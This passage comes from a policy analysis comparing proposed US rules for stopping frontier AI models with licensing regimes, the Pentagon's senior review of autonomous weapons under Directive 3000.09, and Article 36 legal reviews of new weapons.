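| Until somebody decides | Public release waits | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead |
| Who must make the case | The company | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Department |
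| Who decides | The internet regulator | The Secretary, with court review later | A federal judge |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Officials are not satisfied | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |

The two American plans give courts different roles. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could not normally review an order until it became final, and could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge who disagreed with the order might still have to uphold it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

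On June 12, 2026, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of US export restrictions and restored it on July 1 after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government can therefore already stop some models, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Both plans would limit this power. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, might still be able to act. Anthropic's draft appears to go further and bar every other department from suspending a model.

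Both plans would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would also bar any new state rule that requires certification or "other approval" before a model is released, if the rule concerns catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore prevent California from creating such a licence, and it would not create a federal one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that this part of the bill has no expiry date.

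Congress had passed neither plan by early December. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined package could reach a vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the default does to the evidence

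A licensing system and a court can reach opposite results on the same evidence. Suppose the question is whether a model could give real help to somebody building a biological weapon. The developer must show that the chance of this is no more than 10% to get a licence, whereas the government must show that it is more than 50% to get a court order against the model. If the evidence puts the chance at 30%, neither can prove its case, so the model is kept off the market under the licensing system but stays on it if the decision is left to a court.

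Suppose 100 models go through each system. Based on the evidence, the estimated chance of danger is 5% for 60 models, 30% for another 30 and 60% for the last 10, and these estimates are accurate on average.

| | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 3 | 25 |
| Court order | 12 | 4 |

The licence prevents nine dangerous releases and blocks 21 additional safe models. It is the better choice if a dangerous release does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a safe model. Most people would accept that this is true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not of a chatbot that sometimes gives bad financial advice. This is a good reason to limit licences to models that could do very serious damage.

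The table treats the evidence as fixed, but the two systems give developers different reasons to produce it. Under a licence, a developer whose model is one of the uncertain 30 has a strong reason to pay for more tests, and most of those models would eventually be approved, since 21 of them are safe. Under a court route, the developer is already selling its model and further tests could only hurt it, so the government would have to find the evidence, mostly from inside the company it wants to stop.

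The FRONTIER Act's verifiers partly solve this problem, because they could look at the company's records without waiting for the government to build a case. Anthropic's draft relies on periodic assessments, so a model might be on the market for some time before an evaluator looked at it closely. In both plans, developers would choose and pay their evaluators, as applicants did at Coast IRB. But the FRONTIER Act adds a safeguard that Coast's customers never faced, since Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it.

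Both plans refer to a risk, so the government would not have to prove that a disaster was going to happen. Showing that the risk was "imminent" would be harder. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon might pose a serious risk for years without anyone being able to say that an attack was close. The FRONTIER Act sets a more demanding standard for safeguards, which must be good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the verifiers apply that standard, and failing to meet it is not enough for an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix inadequate safeguards early.

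American judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is ready, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could be just as quick. But neither kind of order can undo a release. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may have a copy. Even if the model runs only on the company's own computers, many customers may depend on it by the time the government acts, which makes a suspension harder to order, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

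### Arguments about licensing

The case for a licence rests largely on competition between developers. Jackson pointed out that when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A careful company cannot count on its rivals to be equally careful. A licence would hold every developer to the same standard, so a company that delayed a release would lose less. In a related criticism, Americans for Responsible Innovation says the FRONTIER Act would leave each developer to weigh the benefits of a risky release against dangers that fall mostly on other people.

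The most obvious drawback is delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, had released GPT-6 Astra by September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If reviews took three to six months, as they do in China, GPT-5.6 might still have been under review when GPT-6.1 Astra was ready. The delay would sometimes hold back better safeguards as well as new capabilities. But the CAC has to handle hundreds of services a year, while an American office that reviewed only the most capable models would have far fewer applications and could assign more people to each.

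Industry could also capture the licensing office. The organisations that drafted China's standard include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, all of which offer services that the standard covers. The standard might have been unworkable without their engineers' knowledge of the subject. But large companies can handle thousands of test questions and months of waiting more easily than a new competitor can, so they may not mind expensive rules. Other kinds of regulation carry the same risk of capture. For example, Anthropic drafted a law that would require the government to meet a high standard of proof before it could stop the company.

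Politicians often warn that regulation will help China. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of an earlier draft of the federal legislation, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Houchin was talking about differing state laws, but opponents of a licence can make the same argument. China is an awkward example for them, because it has reviewed public AI services before release since 2023 and by June 2026 had more than 700 million users of generative AI. The number of users does not show that the review placed little burden on companies. Bit Wise thought the review might push companies towards business customers or lead them to launch abroad first. A licence to sell in the United States would apply to foreign models offered there, but it could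 not slow a foreign developer that did not offer its models there.

A more serious objection is that governments can misuse the power to refuse. Chinese officials test how models answer questions about Xi Jinping, and the country's popular chatbots decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A president who disliked a company could try to have its application held up, even though an American licensing office would have a different legal mandate and the Constitution would protect speech. The company would have no decision to challenge while the review dragged on. Anthropic's court route protects developers well against this kind of misuse. The FRONTIER Act protects them less, because the Secretary who issues a provisional order also decides the outcome of the hearing on it.

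Other bills differ in who could stop a model and when. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to a licence. As described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. By that description, developers would have to take part in the tests, a weaker condition than having to pass them.

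Compulsory testing would still fix a weakness in the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. A verifier might have warned the government earlier, but only the very largest developers would need one. In a June 2026 executive order, the White House asked companies for early access to their models. If the law instead required access and a few weeks' notice, the Secretary could use the bill's emergency powers before the public had the model. The release would still go ahead if the government did not respond, so a slow or hostile office could not block a company by doing nothing.

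## The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

Congress has not required AI companies to get government approval before releasing a model. But the US Department of Defense has required prior approval for some of its own weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Since September 2025, the department has also called itself the Department of War.

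The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although many news reports have implied that it does. The reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve some of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which means making a weapon available for real operations. The directive's flowchart gives a single outcome for a system that fails this review: "Do not develop or field the system." This default is about as strong as one can be, but the public does not know whether the officials have ever approved or refused a weapon.

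### Which weapons need approval

The directive counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous. A person can watch and stop them, but they do not need that person's approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and rank possible targets for the operator and steer itself to the chosen one.

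Autonomous weapons need the senior review unless an exemption applies, and semi-autonomous weapons do not. The exemptions cover:

- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, by striking materiel (military equipment);
- operator-supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels in the field, also by striking materiel;
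- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed systems. It also does not cover software that only recommends targets to people, however much those people rely on it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US operation against Iran. If people chose the targets and the weapons struck only those targets, none of this needed a senior review.

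The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the definition leaves open. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person chose.

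### One drone boat in four roles

Suppose the Navy wants to develop a small drone boat packed with explosives. The boat would wait outside an enemy port, recognise naval supply ships with a camera and ram them as they came out. It would choose its own targets within a 20-kilometre square for up to six hours, because the enemy might jam the boat's radio. The Navy would follow these steps in the flowchart.

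1. Is the boat substantially the same as a system the officials have already approved, or will the Navy use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. The design is new, and "supply ships" is a type of target that no operator has narrowed down to particular ships.
2. Does an operator supervise the boat while it defends a staffed base or a crewed vessel against a sudden or massed attack? No. It is there to attack, and the operator may be out of contact.
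3. Does an operator supervise it while it defends drones or uncrewed vessels? No, for the same reasons.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? No.
5. The boat therefore goes to the senior review. If the officials approve it, the Navy can begin formal development. Otherwise it has to stop.

A different plan for using the boat can change the answer.

| How the Navy plans to use the boat | Senior review? |
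|---|---|
| An operator picks each ship on a screen and the boat steers itself in | No |
| The boat picks any supply ship in the square | Yes |
| The boat protects a staffed naval base from a rush of enemy drone boats, and an operator can stop it | No |
| The boat does the same with nobody supervising | Yes |

The same physical boat could fit any of the four rows, and the service that wants it is the first to judge which one applies. The department's acquisition rules are supposed to make the service document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the directive does not require the service to send that document to the three reviewers. If the service asks, a working group of officials from the policy, engineering, testing, legal and other offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review.

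The trigger also comes fairly late. Formal development starts at a budget and planning decision called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. By then the Navy may have spent years and a lot of money on the boat, which makes a refusal harder.

### What the officials check and who can excuse a weapon

Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three reviewers can block a weapon by refusing approval.

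For the drone boat, the officials would first check the design and the plans. The boat would have to stop, or ask its operator for instructions, if it could not finish its attack within the set time and area. The design would have to account for the risk to fishing boats and guard against hacking, and the Navy would need a plan to test the boat against an enemy trying to fool it. Government lawyers would also have to complete a preliminary legal review. Before the boat was fielded, the Navy would have to show the officials that it worked in realistic conditions, that its crews understood its limits and that engineers could reprogram it quickly if it behaved in unintended ways.

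The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The requirement does not mean that a person must control the weapon by hand. A flexible standard can cover weapons that nobody had thought of in 2012, but it also lets a lenient official approve a weapon that a strict one would refuse, without either breaking a rule.

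A modified weapon goes through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Retraining the boat to attack patrol craft in a crowded river would surely qualify. The modified weapon is compared with the version the officials approved, so a dozen small software updates could together amount to a new system, though someone in the Navy would have to keep track of them. The department must test changes for safety in any case, but the testers cannot take the place of the three reviewers.

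In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the other reviewers to agree. But a waiver covers only the senior review, so other parts of the directive would still require the Navy to test the boat and have lawyers examine it.

The reviewers all work for the department that wants the weapons. The directive is internal policy, not law, so the department's leaders can also rewrite it.

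### Six years without a review

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* contrasts that answer with the ones it got in 2023. In August of that year, a senior official said "we have started that process" but could not give details because they were classified. In September, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and gave no reason.

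At least one weapon therefore seems to have entered the process by the summer of 2023, though the official may have meant only that the new working group was meeting. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons it had reviewed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) stated that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The March 2026 edition replaced this with a statement that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing or had developed them. The change could reflect new information or just careful editing.

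Official statements about humans "in the loop" do not establish whether the military uses weapons that need the senior review. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously (NDTV carried the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). If that is true of every weapon in service, none of them needs the review. But Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 directive, has said that the military has used autonomous weapon systems for decades, including the Phalanx gun that protects ships and bases. Unless the official was distinguishing AI from older kinds of automation, the statement was too sweeping to rely on.

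There are three plausible explanations for the years without a review.

The simplest explanation is that the review requirement covers few weapons. The autonomous weapons that the United States had in 2019 were mostly defensive, and Phalanx almost exactly fits the exemption for defending ships and bases. The department could therefore own many autonomous weapons without having to review any. This probably explains most of the record up to 2019.

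Deterrence may also have played a part. A programme manager who knows that three senior officials will have to review an autonomous mode twice has good reason to keep an operator in charge. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American weapons maker Anduril. By some measures it could fly a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Commanders also distrust weapons that an enemy could hack or confuse, so the directive is not the only reason for this restraint. The restraint does not always improve safety, either. The US government has argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and kill fewer civilians, and a review that discourages the development of weapons of that kind does harm.

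The third possibility is avoidance, in which a service calls a weapon semi-autonomous mainly to escape the review. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring approval for weapons with both kinds of mode, but the test is what the service intends. If the software could pick its own targets and only the manual forbids it, an outsider would have trouble telling avoidance from deterrence. There is no public evidence that any service has avoided the review this way.

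The papers in which the services explain their exemptions could help distinguish between deterrence, avoidance and narrow coverage. Deterrence would show up as designs that once had an autonomous mode but lost it. Under avoidance, the mode would still be in the software. If nobody had ever proposed an autonomous mode, narrow coverage would be enough to explain the record. Congress has not included these papers in its requests.

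### What the department must tell Congress

Congress has responded to the secrecy by adding rights to information in its annual defence policy act. When it was about to require yearly lists of weapons, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials had been "tight-lipped" about which platforms had been reviewed and what the outcomes were.

| Defence act | What the department must report | When |
|---|---|---|
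| 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| 2025, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | Yearly, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Every waiver, with its rationale, the weapon it covers and how long it should last | Within 30 days |

AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the text of the provision on the yearly lists in its entry *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The first report had to cover everything up to that point, so the committees should have learned from it whether the count was still zero, as it was in 2019. The department must write its reports in unclassified form but can put the details in a classified annex. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer, published three months after the deadline, described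 the reporting requirement but did not disclose the contents of any report.

The list of weapons not approved is especially useful because outsiders could not otherwise learn of a refusal inside the Pentagon. A committee that saw several refusals could ask what the services had done next. The 2026 act added legal reviews to the yearly reports, so the committees can also learn about weapons that the lawyers rejected.

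The waiver notices, whose wording appears in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, make it riskier to invent an emergency, because the deputy secretary has to give a reason that members of both parties will read. The waiver does not need Congress's agreement, however, and the notice can arrive 30 days later, when the weapon may already have killed someone. A committee that objects has to use its other powers, such as calling officials to testify or cutting the weapon's funding in a later budget.

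None of these duties covers a weapon that never enters the review process. If the Navy decides, even wrongly, that its drone boat is semi-autonomous, the boat will need no waiver and won't appear on any list. The department could also report fewer weapons by widening the exemptions. The duty to report waivers carries over to any directive that replaces 3000.09, but an exempt weapon needs no waiver. Congress would be told only that the rules had changed, and would have to work out from that notice which weapons were newly exempt. A yearly list of exempt autonomous weapons would close most of this gap with little extra work, since the services are already supposed to record why a weapon is exempt.

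### A rewrite due in September 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The order followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of the company's models in fully autonomous weapons.

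The memorandum contains no instruction to drop the senior review. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, so an official could cite it in support of a stricter directive or a looser one. The complaint about bureaucracy suggests that the White House expected a looser one.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) argued that hasty changes could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such an attack by tampering with a weapon the Pentagon had rushed into service. He added that allies might then close their bases to US forces. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and requested answers by June 26. NOTUS reported the following week that Gallego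 had not heard back.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology, and that the military would prioritise reliability in any case because it does not want weapons that fail. The reliability argument is fair for malfunctions that endanger the user, but weaker for errors that harm fishermen or drivers in another country. Horowitz still wanted Congress to put the role of human judgment into law.

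The review seems likely to have more to do than it did before 2019. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new, unpublished targeting principles. According to the Bloomberg story, they say that the speed of future wars may require the armed forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". Weapons built to attack at that speed would not fit the exemptions for defence, so under the 2023 rules each would need the three officials' consent, a waiver or a dubious label.

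The deadline for the rewrite was September 3, 2026, but as of early December there was no public sign that the department had issued a new version. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the work quietly, as it did with the targeting principles. If it has changed the directive, the defence committees should have received a notice within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know whether the rewrite is finished.

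### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

The senior review is a weak check on the Pentagon while the Pentagon can rewrite the rule that requires it in 90 days. On June 10, five days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would make the review a legal requirement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the bill as friendly to autonomous weapons, since it urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. But the bill also specifies what human judgment requires, including a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the weapon chose its targets. The department would have to keep data on failures and near misses, which could reveal a lax review that would not show up in refusal rates.

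The committee based most of this on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As written, the bill is stronger than the directive in some places and weaker in others. It would start the review earlier, before prototyping, and make approvals expire after three years. It would also require review of weapons that the department had exempted under the directive, unless the bill had its own exception for them, and this would expose any past avoidance of review. The only waiver in its review rules would let the department postpone the final legal review during a conflict or for a compelling national interest.

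The bill would also reduce the number of reviewers. The under secretary for research and engineering would decide alone, and would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. If each official had an even chance of noticing a serious flaw, a single reviewer would miss it half the time, while three working independently would all miss it only one time in eight. In practice the three officials rely on the same working group, so if the group overlooks something, they probably all will. But their jobs differ, and an under secretary responsible for new technology may be keener on a new weapon than one responsible for relations with allies.

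The workload would also grow, because the bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. Read literally, that phrase includes target-recommendation software, which the directive leaves out, and possibly many office tools. One under secretary would have to verify all of it and renew each approval every three years, and could end up as overloaded as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

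A more unusual provision would let the secretary, after a review, exempt a weapon that no human monitors continuously if it was safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption would hold only if none of them objected within 30 days. Each committee would thus become a body that can only approve or refuse, and its silence would count as approval. The courts might not accept this, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot veto executive decisions except by passing a law.

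The Senate text had not become law by mid-November 2026. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on the defence bill, but the motion needed 60 votes. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, so the vote was not a judgment on the weapons rules. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 records that on July 23 senators withdrew the motion to take up the bill.

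The House passed its own version on July 22. Liang calls the House committee's version "sparer" than the Senate's. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves more of the content to the department. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will have to start again if it does not pass before January, but in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

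### What it costs to refuse a counter-drone weapon

While Congress was debating how to protect the reviews, Hegseth was trying to speed up approvals in another field, counter-drone weapons. Unknown drones had been flying over American military bases, in some cases apparently in coordinated swarms. Hegseth issued a memorandum on the subject in late September 2026, and it became public in early October.

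According to the department's summary, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, an official who denies a request to use a counter-drone weapon must send written reasons to a task force that coordinates the Pentagon's work on drones. If an official has not decided within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Safety reviewers may not repeat a review of the same weapon for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk.

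Under these rules, a weapon still cannot proceed without explicit approval, but people who can end a delay learn of it. Officials can also give temporary or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, which is often better than having to choose between yes and no. Written reasons also help, because a proposer can answer them and an auditor can check them later.

The summary asks for written reasons only for refusals, which could push officials to approve weapons they would otherwise refuse. Hegseth issued a corrected version on November 5, which tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Under the scores used earlier for AI systems (1 for a safe approval, −9 for an unsafe one and 0 for a refusal), an official approves a weapon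 when at least 90% confident that it is safe. Suppose that a refusal instead scores −1 for the official because of the paperwork and trouble with superiors. If *p* is the chance that a weapon is safe, approving it is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9. This is at least −1 when *p* is 80% or higher, so the official's threshold for approval falls to 80%. If the official approves 100 weapons that each have an 85% chance of being safe, the armed forces can expect 85 safe weapons and 15 unsafe ones, for a total score of 85 − (9 × 15) = −50. If approvals needed equally careful written reasons, the penalties would cancel out and the threshold would return to 90%.

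Hegseth would probably reply that officials were already too cautious. An official who would be blamed for an accident, but not for a base left undefended, may insist on 97% confidence when 90% would be right. In that case, some pressure to be less cautious is an improvement. It is hard to say whether the memorandum corrects a bias or creates one, because nobody has published figures on how many counter-drone requests officials had refused or delayed, or how many of those refusals were mistakes.

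The department's summary does not mention Directive 3000.09. Many counter-drone weapons would not need the senior review anyway, because they defend bases against materiel under an operator's supervision. A weapon that attacked drones without an operator's supervision would need it, but the summary does not specify whether the three senior officials would then face the 30-day limit.

Faster decisions need more staff to prepare them, and the Pentagon seems to be short of such staff. A Government Accountability Office study of ten of the department's AI projects, published in October 2026, found that only 3 of 10 authorised posts for responsible AI were filled. A project that neglects the study's tenets for responsible AI can still go ahead, because they are not an approval rule. But the directive requires the senior reviewers to check that an AI weapon is consistent with the department's AI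 principles, and they need specialists to do that well. They also depend on the office that tests weapons in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The department also asked for $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme, so the testers may soon have many more weapons to examine.

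## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

The Pentagon's senior review covers a small class of weapons under a directive that the department can rewrite. Most other armed forces have a broader treaty duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to check whether every new weapon is lawful. More than 170 states have joined the protocol.

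### What the article requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing.

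A weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances cannot lawfully enter service. If it would be unlawful only in some, reviewers should set limits on its use. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which reviewers could allow against buildings and vehicles with nobody nearby, but not against people. Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

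The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts studying it, earlier than the Pentagon's senior review. The first review can be brief, with a closer one during development. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review rather than rely on one by the seller or another government.

Article 36 does not specify who must conduct the review. It can be a standing committee, a single official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that a commander could properly assess a complicated AI system. The article also does not specify what a state must do after a negative finding, or require the state to publish it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016), other parties to the protocol may ask how a state conducts its reviews. The ICRC wants states to share their procedures but does not insist on seeing the results.

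Many states may not conduct the reviews at all. Buchan repeats an estimate from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them, which would be roughly one party in ten. The estimate dates from 2019, and some governments may review weapons in secret, but other states have no reason to believe a review procedure exists if everything about it is secret.

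### Who decides, and whether a refusal binds

The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) is the best public comparison and covers nine countries. It relies on governments' own answers to a questionnaire, and some of the rules may have changed since.

| | Who reviews the weapon | Effect of a negative finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | An independent delegation | Not binding |
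| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry think tank | Not stated in the published rules |
| New Zealand | The defence force's director of legal services | The weapon may not enter service, and nobody can appeal |
| Netherlands | A committee of senior defence officials, which advises the minister | The minister's decision binds the armed forces |
| United States | A lawyer authorised by the part of the Pentagon buying the weapon | The Pentagon may not buy the weapon |

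Sweden created its delegation for reviewing weapons in 1974. A Swedish official described it in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2009), which covers a 2007 conference. The delegation then had eight members, including lawyers, doctors, officers and weapons engineers. The government chose them but could not influence their decisions. They could start a review themselves and ask an agency to redesign a weapon, consider alternatives or restrict its use, but the agency could appeal to the government. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the delegation's decisions do not bind anyone. Its weapons experts come from the defence agencies that must submit projects to it.

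The British reviewers are three serving lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). They work outside the three services' chains of command, usually for three years. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it, when the ministry commits to buying it and when the weapon enters service. Two lawyers must sign each review. The procurement team sees the draft first to correct technical mistakes, which also gives it a chance to dispute the findings. The lawyers produce "advice", and the ministry's description does not state whether negative advice stops a purchase. A minister would find it awkward to buy a weapon that military lawyers had called unlawful, but that is a weaker constraint than a rule against buying it.

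New Zealand has the clearest rule, under which a weapon that fails the director's review may not be developed, acquired or brought into service. The director's approval is therefore required, whereas the Swedish delegation is independent but formally only advisory. However, the director's authority comes from orders issued by the chief of the defence force, who could presumably change them, so the director is less independent than the delegation.

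Advisory findings may still have a good deal of influence. Belgium reported that its armed forces usually follow its commission's advice, and Norway reported that its committee's findings "carry significant weight". Both governments had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a written opinion that a weapon is illegal would be damaging evidence if soldiers later used the weapon and killed civilians.

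The United States has not joined the protocol and does not accept that Article 36 binds it as customary law. But Pentagon policy has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The army, navy and air force each have their own rules. Their lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause needless injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a banned class. If it passes, they consider whether any special legal restrictions apply to its type.

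Every weapon needs this legal review, including those exempt from the senior review under Directive 3000.09. But the legal review is fairly narrow, because the Pentagon holds that whether an attack is lawful usually depends on the facts of the operation, so questions about targeting seldom decide whether a weapon is legal. An AI weapon that is accurate enough to attack military targets in some setting could pass, even if it would be dangerous elsewhere. The reviewing lawyer can recommend training or rules for settings where it would be dangerous, but generally cannot impose them alone.

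### What the reviews have changed

Governments have published very little about the results of their reviews. Sweden's delegation was conducting about two or three reviews a year as of 2017. None of the nine governments gave SIPRI a count of refusals or named a weapon that its reviewers had stopped.

The Dutch reviewers warn a service early if they are likely to refuse a weapon, so that it can withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. A count of refusals would therefore miss some of their influence. They have also approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Operating instructions or orders from the chief of defence make these conditions binding on the troops. This is the best evidence in the compendium that legal review has practical effects, but it would be stronger if the Netherlands had published examples, since some of the conditions might only repeat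 what a competent soldier would do anyway.

The closest thing to a documented change concerns Belgian non-lethal weapons that fire projectiles. Researchers at the Royal Military Academy fired at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impact numerically. Using their results, the legal commission suggested lawful ways to use such weapons and recommended guidelines for users, notably on safe distances. Reviewers would need the same kind of evidence to give such specific advice on an AI system, but it is much harder to collect.

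### Why one review is not enough for AI

Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call the reviews "essential but insufficient", partly because an ordinary review happens at a fixed point and assumes that the weapon will stay much the same afterwards. That is true of an artillery shell, but suppliers increasingly provide military AI as a service and keep updating or retraining it after delivery.

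Some systems may also keep learning while in use. Buchan warns that they can develop behaviour nobody saw in testing, including unlawful behaviour. Lawyers who approved such a system may therefore know little about what it will do months later.

A weapon's performance can change even if its software does not. Suppose the explosive drone boat from the Pentagon example mistakes 1% of fishing boats for naval supply ships in clear weather and 10% in heavy rain. If 90% of the tests took place in clear weather and the rest in heavy rain, the average error rate in testing was 1.9% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). On a coast where it rains heavily 60% of the time and is clear otherwise, the rate would be 6.4%, more than three times as high.

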